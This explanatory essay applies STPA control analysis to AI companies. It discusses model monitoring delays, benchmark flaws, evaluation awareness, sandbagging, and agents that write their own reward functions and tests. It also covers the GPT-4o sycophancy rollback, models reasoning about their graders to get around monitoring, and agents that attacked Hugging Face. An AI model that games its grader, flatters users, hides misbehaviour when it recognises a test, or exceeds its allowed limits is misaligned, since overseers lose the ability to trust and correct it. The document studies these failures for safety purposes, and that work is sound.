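Models may also reason about the grader. Researchers at OpenAI use the term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the task's scenario. They do not consider it harmful in itself, but a model needs it to get around monitoring, and it may stop appearing in the written reasoning as training continues. Unlike a refrigerator, which has no process model of its thermostat, a language model can have a process model of its grader, so developers cannot assume that their feedback is independent of what they are measuring.

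### When models do the controller's work

A grader already does part of a controller's work, and coding agents (models that write and run software with little supervision between steps) can do much more of it. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In a September post, it reported that as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision.

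These are the company's own figures, and the second relies on ratings by its own models. The first figure covers all kinds of code, and a person may still have decided what the code should do. But training code includes the reward function and determines what the graders can read, so a model could now introduce the kind of error that exposed the reasoning. Redwood expects such errors to become more likely as developers hand over more work, because current models mainly try to do well in ways that training might check.

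In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to reconstruct a control structure for a coding agent inside a generic AI company. A software engineer and a safety and security team control the agent, which controls the codebase at the bottom of the structure.

One unsafe control action in this structure occurs when the safety team stops the agent only after it has produced harmful outputs. The stop command works as its designers intended but comes too late. The team may have recognized the danger in time but had to wait for an internal procedure, or the warning may have been stuck in a queue.

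Public documents suggest that the second explanation is realistic. Carlucci and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe reviewing their coding agents' sessions after they end, so a warning may arrive when the code is already in use. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that OpenAI's delay is about 30 minutes and that people at Anthropic read roughly 30 summaries a week.

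*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists this mismatch of speed as a way to lose control. When events happen too fast for a person to react, the person has to predict them instead, and may predict a complex AI system badly. The paper covers only human controllers of AI systems in operation. It leaves out development and AI controllers, but its argument about speed seems to apply to both at least as strongly.

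OpenAI's monitoring of its training runs shows how long a human decision can take. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of a problem. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour.

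People can respond faster than these limits. In one case in September 2026, the alert came within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's guidelines also call for a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This is sensible because the run then pauses even if the person responsible is absent or overloaded. But false alarms will now delay training, and a team under pressure may want to raise the threshold for an alert.

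A developer can also limit in advance what the model can do. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes training its most advanced models with no live internet access. Such a limit works however fast the model acts, as long as it has no gaps.

Carlucci and colleagues describe a problem with coding agents that faster monitoring would not solve, in which an agent's own code and tests gradually become the standard for judging its later work. If the agent tends to overlook a certain kind of error, its tests will miss that error too. In training, an agent that misunderstood the purpose of a reward could write both the reward function and a test that the function passes. The researchers derived this pattern from public documents and have not confirmed that it occurs in practice.

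An STPA can treat the model as one controller among several. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) does this for an AI tool that helps with hazard analysis. The controllers include the language model, the programs that check its output, and an on-call engineer. The hazards include an unlogged call to the model and a report released with unresolved errors.

Records matter just as much when models grade or generate training data. OpenAI's guidelines say developers should be able to trace every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, including the data it produced and the attempts it scored. Without these records, a developer who discovers a faulty grader cannot tell which later models were trained on its scores.

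## Evaluation as feedback

The person who approves a model for release has usually run few of the tests. An executive may form a belief about the model from a table of scores and a page on each serious risk. In control terms, the evaluation is a sensor, the score is its reading, and the executive's belief is the process model that the reading updates. The sensor includes the test questions, the software through which the model uses tools, the program that grades its work, and the people who choose which results go into the table.

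A nurse can trust a refrigerator's temperature display if somebody has checked the thermometer against a better one and its scale covers the temperatures that matter. The temperature also doesn't depend on whether the nurse is looking. AI evaluators have had trouble with all three points.

### What an hour of work measures

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI models can do on their own, expresses a model's ability as a length of time. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to the model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve of this form:

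chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The tasks behind the "12 hours" figure are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear criteria that a program can check. A manager who doesn't know this may conclude that the model can do a day and a half of anybody's work. METR (2026) noted in January that when it applied the same method to other kinds of tasks, horizons in mathematics were similar, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

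Even within software, the tasks are tidier than most jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the headline result should have been the one for the messier half of METR's original tasks, on which no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Those models are long out of date, but newer figures also show a gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. By comparison, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 in February and put its horizon at 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

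In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes such company data as proof that benchmark horizons are badly misleading. Part of the gap between the two probably comes from a difference in units. METR measures a task by how long it takes a person new to the project, while OpenAI presumably measures it by how long it takes its own staff, and a three-hour job for an insider could take a newcomer much longer. This difference would explain a constant gap, but Naam finds that the gap widened between June and October. A manager who wants to know how much of the company's research could be handed over to agents would learn more from the company's own task records than from METR's chart.

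### Past the end of the scale

A thermometer that stops at 10 °C shows the same reading for vaccine at 11 °C and at 30 °C. METR's measure has a similar limit, because the curve determines h well only if the model fails a fair number of the longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, which is why its range was so wide.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as fewer tasks remained hard for the models. Correcting one modeling mistake had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A company that wanted to act once a model reached 40 hours could not have used this sensor to tell when that had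 happened.

METR's November update adds tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

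Longer tasks also make the scale harder to calibrate, because calibration requires measuring how long each task takes a person. No human succeeded at some of METR's tasks, so METR used a rougher estimate of the human time for those. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. A systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, which is how long the horizon takes to double from one generation of models to the next, changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

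That supports using the chart for its trend, but the trend is also complicated to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that, across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

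### A faulty benchmark and its replacement

SWE-bench Verified was for some time a standard test of how well models fix software. Each problem comes from a real bug report in a public project. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. It solves the problem if the changed code passes tests hidden from the model. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier one and keeping 500.

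OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company rechecked the benchmark. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws. In one, the hidden tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the tests check fixes for three bugs, but the model receives a description of only one.

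The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for a model, and amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible and the rest were sound, a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so most of the remaining gap to 100% would come from flaws in the test.

A second fault raised scores. The projects are public, and models had seen some of the fixes in training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce fixes or exact details of the problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible, which accounted for 6.2 percentage points of its score. Because the flawed tests lowered the total while memorized answers raised it, the total could look reasonable despite both errors.

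OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It then audited that benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Reviewing agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, counted 200 broken tasks out of 731, and human engineers counted 249.

The best model had passed 587 tasks, or 80.3%. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some tests check too little to reject an incomplete fix, and the engineers named this the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks.

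OpenAI tracks coding ability partly to judge how dangerous a model could be. A test that rejects correct work undermines that judgment by making the model look safer than it is. For a customer choosing a coding tool, a test that accepts bad work is the bigger concern.

### Readings that come late

METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon. The model attempts each task six times, about 1,000 runs in all, and people then check the runs in which it may have cheated. METR also has limited staff, so figures for some models take longer or never appear. After the May 8 update, its page listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a figure.

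Judgments about a whole company take months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for the risk that AI automates the company's research. METR published the review on November 5, 113 days later. Task horizons had been doubling about every four months, so by then the newest models could probably manage tasks nearly twice as long as the July models could.

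Anthropic must have known METR's view earlier, since it had the right to remove confidential material before publication. The delay was longest for people outside the company, who could have used an early warning to ask for precautions.

### Models that notice the test

Some language models can recognize that they are being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. They counted cases in which the model's written reasoning showed that it took the situation for an evaluation. They also found evidence that believing they are being tested makes models misbehave less.

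This could distort a result slightly or severely, depending on how many tests the model recognizes. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of the situations it takes for real, never misbehaves in a test it recognizes, and recognizes a share a of the tests. Evaluators then measure a misbehavior rate of (1 − a) × p. If p is 1% and a is 20.6%, they measure about 0.8%, a fairly small error. If a is 95%, they measure 0.05%, one-twentieth of the rate in situations the model takes for real. The model may also recognize tests without writing that it does, so the observed 20.6% is a lower limit on a. It may be best at recognizing the tests that look most like traps, which are often the ones evaluators care about.

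A model being tested for a dangerous ability may fail on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR checked GPT-5 for this by having an AI review the model's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and it also exposed many cases of cheating. This check works only while the model's reasoning remains an accurate record of its thinking. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the results were not misleading.

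### What 300 clean trials allow

Suppose a developer runs 300 independent trials of some dangerous behavior and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^300. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

At 95% confidence, 300 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1%, so the model could still fail up to 10,000 times in a million uses. A model that fails once in a thousand uses would pass the same test 74% of the time. In general, n trials without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n, so a developer who wants to show a rate below one in a million needs about three million failure-free trials.

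The trials also have to be independent, and repeated attempts at the same task often aren't. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. If the 300 trials are 50 prompts with six attempts each, and the model responds to each prompt the same way every time, the developer effectively has only 50 trials, and the upper limit rises to almost 6%.

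The calculation also does not allow for differences between the trials and real use. Suppose that in 2% of uses, people do something no tester thought of, and the model fails in half of those cases. That is again 10,000 failures in a million uses, and more trials of the same kind would not reveal them.

### What testers can order and what they can only report

In aviation, professional testers have worked between designers and users for decades. Montes (2016), in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, an MIT doctoral thesis that Leveson supervised, studies how the US Air Force organizes this work. Montes, an Air Force major, interviewed staff and reviewed policies at Edwards Air Force Base in California. He then tried STPA on one student flight-test project and asked eight professional testers what they thought of the method. His account of who has power over whom therefore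 comes mainly from one organization.

Montes adds a test stage between the development and operation halves of Leveson's control structure. Along with the product, designers give the testers a control structure, a hazard analysis, and a list of what the designers could not predict. The testers correct these, report problems to the designers, and pass the updated analysis to the users. They also send evidence to the agencies that certify the aircraft.

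The test stage has two safety goals, and testers have much more power over one than the other. One goal is to keep the test itself safe, which is especially important in AI because some evaluations in 2026 harmed outsiders. In flight testing, the squadron writes a safety plan, senior engineers and operators from outside the squadron review it, and a manager whose rank depends on the estimated risk must approve it.

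The other goal is to find out whether the product will be safe in use, and here testers can mostly only influence decisions. They can file a deficiency report, but program managers usually give higher priority to reports from the field unless the problem the testers found is critical. A broken part is easy to report, but for a hazard that comes from the way crew, software and procedures interact, the tester has to write a narrative that convinces managers to put it ahead of other reports. According to Montes, success depends on whether the engineer is experienced enough to see the problem, assertive enough to pursue it, and willing to spend the time.

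Even in a safety review, reviewers can set aside a warning because the failure is estimated to be unlikely. A senior safety officer told Montes about a planned test in which a fighter was supposed to drop two new fuel tanks, one under each wing, at the same time. The officer wanted a plan in case one tank stuck. The reviewers did not take this up because the contractor's analysis put the probability of a clean release close to 1. One tank stuck in flight, and the crew had no procedure for it, but the aircraft landed safely.

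### Evaluators inside and outside an AI company

An evaluation team inside an AI company is in much the same position if it can only report. Montes lists questions for deciding who belongs in a control structure for testing, and several would help here. Can the team influence budgets or staffing? Does it define the testing standards, and can it enforce them? Can it request a delay or a stop? A team that can do none of this is a sensor. The diagram should show who receives its findings and what that person can do about them in the release decision.

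The exchange of documents between stages would also carry over well. The training team could give AI evaluators a list of what it could not predict and a record of which public benchmarks were in the training data. With these documents, OpenAI might have found the memorized bug fixes sooner. METR's checklist for GPT-5 is a modest version of this exchange, although an outsider has to take many of the answers on trust.

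Testers cannot fully stand in for users. Montes describes how the Air Force trains test pilots to fly like less experienced ones, for example by having them avoid simulated boundaries that slowly close in around the flight path. He knows of few comparable methods for imitating how ordinary operators supervise a machine or make decisions. A professional who tries to make a chatbot misbehave probably also struggles to act like a tired or trusting user.

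Air Force testers and designers at least report to the same command. An outside AI evaluator depends on the company for access and cannot give it orders, but it can publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive internal data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

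The redactions matter because a company's public account of a measurement can differ from its private one. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR had read. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. The public version left out most of this uncertainty.

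ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the redactions. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious reason to withhold the details from the public, but a weaker one to withhold them from a regulator or a second evaluator bound to secrecy, who could check METR's reasoning without publishing them.

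## Integration and release decisions

Once a developer has trained and tested a model, people decide what kind of product to make from it. They put filters around the model to block unwanted prompts and outputs, and choose a threshold for each filter. They may also restrict what the model itself can produce. Then they decide who gets access, and whether to release the product, delay it, or withdraw it if something goes wrong.

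These decisions are all control actions. Approving a release is unsafe if the product would harm its users, and a withdrawal can come too late. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can reverse most of these decisions, so it needs good feedback after the release as well as before.

### A demo built from three models

Rismani and colleagues analyzed integration and release decisions in the second scope of their text-to-image study, which covers a public demo that combines three models. The first checks the user's prompt for sexual content, the second generates 16 images, and the third checks the images before the user sees them.

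The control structure has two human controllers, the responsible ML team and the product team, and the three models are automated controllers. The responsible ML team has four of the six human control actions. It chooses the thresholds for both filters and designs new filters where the existing ones fall short. The product team has the other two. It sets the image model's parameters while fine-tuning it (training it a little further for this product), and it restricts what the model may draw, such as certain shapes or colors.

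The researchers found 16 unsafe control actions, and their appendix prints eight of them.

| Team and target | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible ML team, prompt filter | Does not update the threshold for this product | No image; unsafe image |
| Responsible ML team, prompt filter | Sets an inappropriate threshold | No image; unsafe image |
| Responsible ML team, prompt filter | Designs new filters too late for the release | Unsafe image |
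| Responsible ML team, prompt filter | Designs filters that block most of the prompts users want to enter | No image |
| Product team, image model | Does not set suitable parameters | Image does not match the prompt |
| Product team, image model | Sets constraints that rule out images users want | No image |
| Responsible ML team, image filter | Does not update the threshold for this product | Unsafe image |
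| Responsible ML team, image filter | Delivers new filters too late | Unsafe image |

The table links an outdated threshold on the prompt filter to two hazards, but it links the same mistake on the image filter only to unsafe images, although an outdated image filter could just as well block harmless ones. Both entries for the image filter involve letting too much through, so a team that worked from this list alone might never ask whether that filter was too strict.

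According to the study, the product team may set the wrong constraints on the image model because it never sees what the image filter blocks. The responsible ML team designed that filter, and the diagram shows no feedback from the filter to the product team.

Suppose 1% of the images a model generates are unsafe and a filter catches 90% of those. Unsafe images that get past the filter then make up 0.1% of all images generated. With 16 images per prompt, about 1.6% of prompts show the user at least one unsafe image (1 − 0.999¹⁶, if unsafe images occur independently). The product team then fine-tunes the model to make its pictures more vivid, and the share of unsafe images rises to 3%. The filter still catches 90% of unsafe images, but about 4.7% of prompts now show the user at least one.

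The filter's count of blocked images would reveal the change at once, because the filter now blocks 2.7% of images instead of 0.9%. But the product team doesn't receive that count. The responsible ML team might receive it, but may not know that the other team has just changed the model.

The study's FMEA has the same weakness. The only check it lists for faults in the prompt filter is the product team's monitoring of user complaints, which gives a detection score of 7 out of 10. A filter that has fallen behind new inappropriate language scores 6 × 7 × 7 = 294, and one that rejects harmless prompts scores 7 × 5 × 7 = 245. People who wanted inappropriate images are unlikely to complain about getting them, so an outdated filter may be harder to detect than a score of 7 implies.

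The third scope follows a filmmaker who uses the demo to make a video for a client. It has three control actions (the client's requirements, the filmmaker's prompts, and the video's message to its viewers) and nine unsafe control actions. In one, the filmmaker gives up after the first few prompts produce disappointing images. In another, the filmmaker cannot enter a prompt because the demo blocks it. The responsible ML team chose the threshold for blocking prompts and may never hear from the filmmaker.

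### An update that flattered its users

The image demo is a reconstruction, but OpenAI has described a real release decision in some detail. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who judge their answers instead of giving better ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

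OpenAI had tested several training changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. They included better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that combining them weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.8. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.64. Three changes are then proposed, each moving 10 percentage points of weight from the main signal to the ratings. With any one of them, the honest answer still wins, by 0.71 to 0.66. With all three, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65, which testing each change separately would not reveal.

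### What OpenAI knew before the launch

OpenAI also tested the combined model. The table shows the feedback that its post describes.

| Source of feedback | What it offered | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test messages | Results that generally looked good | Favored the launch |
| Safety evaluations | A check mostly on harm by malicious users | Could block a launch |
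| Hands-on testing by experts | A feeling among some testers that the behavior was slightly off | Counted against the launch but did not prevent it |
| A/B test, a trial with a small number of users | Signs that users liked the new version | Decided the matter |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Nothing, because the release process had none | None |
| Research on emotional reliance | Nothing yet for release decisions | None |

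Accounts of the expert testing differ. OpenAI writes that the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. In the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, found the new version too eager to validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

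Both accounts could be true if the discussion on Slack never became part of the formal test results. If the warning was vague, the company mainly needed better tests, but if it was clear and managers overruled it, the company also needed to reconsider who could stop a launch.

Neither account names the person who made the final decision. OpenAI writes only that "we" decided. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, and that the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. Four employees told them that users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the new version.

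### The launch as an unsafe control action

An STPA reading of the episode is an interpretation of the accounts by OpenAI and the journalists, since neither drew a control structure. In this reading, OpenAI's managers (controller) give (type) approval for general release (action) when the model habitually validates users' harmful beliefs and impulses (context). The hazard is a widely used chatbot that encourages people to act against their own interests.

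OpenAI already had a safety constraint against sycophancy in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that OpenAI had deployed a model with goals so clearly different from the ones it wanted. The company had no reliable way to check before release whether the model met the constraint.

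The A/B test was a poor substitute for the experts' impressions. Such tests at OpenAI include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company had just added the same kind of ratings to the reward. Training had pushed the model toward answers that earned a thumbs-up, and the test partly measured how often it got one. A good result was likely whether or not the answers had improved. Carlucci and colleagues include this pattern among their general loss scenarios, as feedback that is accurate but measures a proxy for the property that matters. The experts' impressions were worth taking seriously, even if they were vague, because they were at least independent of the ratings.

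The decision rule was also at fault. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but tests for problems such as hallucination and deception were used more to track progress. Managers therefore had numbers in favor of the launch and only impressions against it, and no rule gave those impressions much weight. The launch probably looked fairly ordinary to them. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o within a year, and it expected this update to be so subtle that the company did not announce it proactively.

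### Withdrawing the update

Feedback came much faster after the launch. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, user reactions and internal signals had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Changing the system prompt was quick, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that such changes have a more limited effect than further training.

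Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, although OpenAI described its responses as more balanced. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that the "last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI would have lost improvements in math, science and coding if it had gone back further.

Carlucci and colleagues list as a hazard any deployment that creates technical or operational dependencies that prevent a safe rollback. OpenAI may well have been technically able to roll back further, but it did not want to give up the improvements.

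### What changed afterwards

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer post on May 2, OpenAI promised to let behavioral problems, such as deception or unreliability, block a launch even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. Letting behavioral problems block a launch changes the decision rule, and the tests and volunteers add feedback.

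OpenAI was using the new tests by August 2025. For GPT-5, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, OpenAI found that sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

A model that has learned to lower a score should do well on a test that uses a similar score, so the result on the fixed messages has some of the same weakness as the thumbs-up ratings had in April. The measurements on real conversations are better evidence that users got less flattery, but if OpenAI used the same scoring method for both, both would miss any flattery that the method fails to detect.

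OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced further evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance, which the release process had ignored in April. OpenAI has clearly added feedback. These documents are weaker evidence that the decision rule changed, because none of them describes managers stopping a launch over a qualitative warning. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley told employees that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The number of daily users is closely related to the measure that had favored the April update.

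### Release rules as control algorithms

In STPA, a controller's decision rule is its control algorithm. A company's release rules are control algorithms that people carry out, and an analyst can ask which conditions trigger an action and how anyone would know those conditions hold.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains rules of this kind. Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. It was a comprehensive rewrite that relies on roadmaps for safety work and reports on risk. It also dropped the company's pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. As Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), and Transformer in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In simplified form, the rule changed like this:

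- Before: if safeguards are inadequate, pause.
- Version 3.0: if safeguards are inadequate and the company has a significant lead, pause.

The old rule required feedback about Anthropic's own models and safeguards. The new one also requires an estimate of the company's lead, and Anthropic can see little of its competitors' unreleased models. If it underestimates its lead, it will continue when its own rule calls for a pause. The size of the lead also doesn't affect the hazard inside the company, since a model with inadequate safeguards is just as dangerous whether a competitor is a month or a year behind.

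After the change, the rule no longer enforces the safety constraint on Anthropic's own models in every case. A defender of the change could argue that a pause by one developer achieves little if a less careful one soon reaches the same capabilities, and that may be right about the total risk to society.

In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was allowed to do. If the report is accurate, someone with the authority to stop a launch received a test result and acted on it. The result concerned the model's behavior, which OpenAI had promised in May 2025 to treat as a possible reason to block a launch.

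Outsiders can't learn from one decision how reliably a model must stay within its limits before OpenAI will release it. They could learn this in advance from a published rule, but not whether the company will follow it. Pausing development prevents the company from finishing a more capable model, while shelving a release only keeps an existing model from the public. Employees could still use the shelved model unless the company separately restricted internal use. OpenAI announced such restrictions in September, when it said it would pause other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models.

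Both companies have since announced further changes. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI planned new rules after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. These evaluators could improve the feedback that informs release decisions, but they could stop a release only if the companies gave them that power.

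### Keeping safeguards matched to the model

A release decision happens at one moment, but the model and its safeguards can change afterwards. Carlucci and colleagues propose a constraint that applies for as long as a model is in use. It has three parts:

- Safeguards must always match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy of the deployed model.
- If the model gets ahead of its safeguards, the developer must detect the mismatch, then strengthen the safeguards or limit what the model may do.
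- If harm has already occurred, the developer must stop the model, check everything it did during the mismatch, and repair the damage. The model may resume work only when the developer has validated the safeguards against the abilities it has shown.

The researchers wrote this constraint for coding agents inside a generic AI company, but the same reasoning applies to a public release. The word "actual" makes the constraint demanding, because developers only have estimates of what a model can do, and those estimates can be too low or out of date. A cautious developer would therefore compare the highest plausible estimate of the model's capabilities with the lowest plausible estimate of what the safeguards can handle.

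OpenAI took a similar precaution about GPT-5's capabilities. It said it had no definitive evidence that the reasoning version could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for that level of capability.

The constraint also requires feedback about the safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that developers regularly measure how much agent activity their monitoring covers and how long it takes to intervene after an alert. Developers should also compare the amount of agent-written code with the amount reviewers can handle, check the quality of a sample of reviews, and track the number and age of exceptions to permission rules.

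A description of the safeguards at release cannot replace these measurements, because safeguards can weaken through a series of reasonable decisions. Staff may grant one exception after another, or remove a monitoring rule that has never caught anything. A model upgrade can immediately open a gap if the monitors are still set up for the previous model, as with the outdated filter thresholds in the image demo. Because detailed figures could help an attacker, the researchers recommend publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence.

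Someone must also have the authority to respond to a mismatch. In public documents from AI companies, Carlucci and colleagues found a role that lets an executive authorize temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete. The documents also describe some ability to pause or restrict a model, but not who would do it or what feedback that person would receive. The companies may have assigned this responsibility internally without disclosing it.

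The constraint compares safeguards with capabilities and autonomy, so it might not have prevented the GPT-4o release. The April update was not a large advance in either, and the harm depended on the model's manner and on how people used it. OpenAI later wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. To keep safeguards adequate, a developer would also need feedback on what people use the model for and how it affects them.

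## Hazards that appear only at the level of the organization

Leveson's claim that accidents can happen without a component failure applies to an AI company's people and teams as well as its programs. An analyst who finds a hazard in the company's work can therefore ask whether the hazard would remain if every person, tool and model met its own specification.

A hazard is organizational-level if it would remain even when all the people and components did their jobs correctly, so making them more reliable at those jobs will not remove it. This test is a new application of Leveson's claim, and neither she nor the developers of PHASE have published it.

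### Applying the test

In their work on PHASE, Rismani and colleagues found three broad kinds of unsafe control action in AI systems, and the test gives different results for them. In the first kind, a controller malfunctions, as when an insulin pump fails to release the correct dose. This hazard disappears if the pump meets its specification. The second kind comes from poor design decisions or misuse, such as a badly chosen filter threshold. In that example, the result depends on whether anyone had specified what the threshold must achieve.

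The third kind comes from poor coordination or communication. Developers may receive incomplete or incorrect safety requirements, or have too little time to meet them before the product's deadline. This hazard can remain even if everybody does their job.

The test works only if the analyst settles the specifications first. If the chief executive's job description includes "keep our products safe", every hazard counts as the chief executive's failure and none is organizational. The same happens if the analyst adds duties to people's jobs after an accident. The specifications should be the ones people work to, such as their written duties, their targets, and the tests a model has to pass.

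Some hazards are only partly organizational. If GPT-4o had followed OpenAI's rule against sycophancy, the April 2025 update would not have caused the harm it did, but the gap in the release tests would have remained.

The remedy for an organizational-level hazard is usually a new duty or a new connection between people. Once the duty is part of somebody's job, what remains is the ordinary hazard that this person may fail to do it. This is still an improvement, because a missed duty is easier to notice than one that was never assigned.

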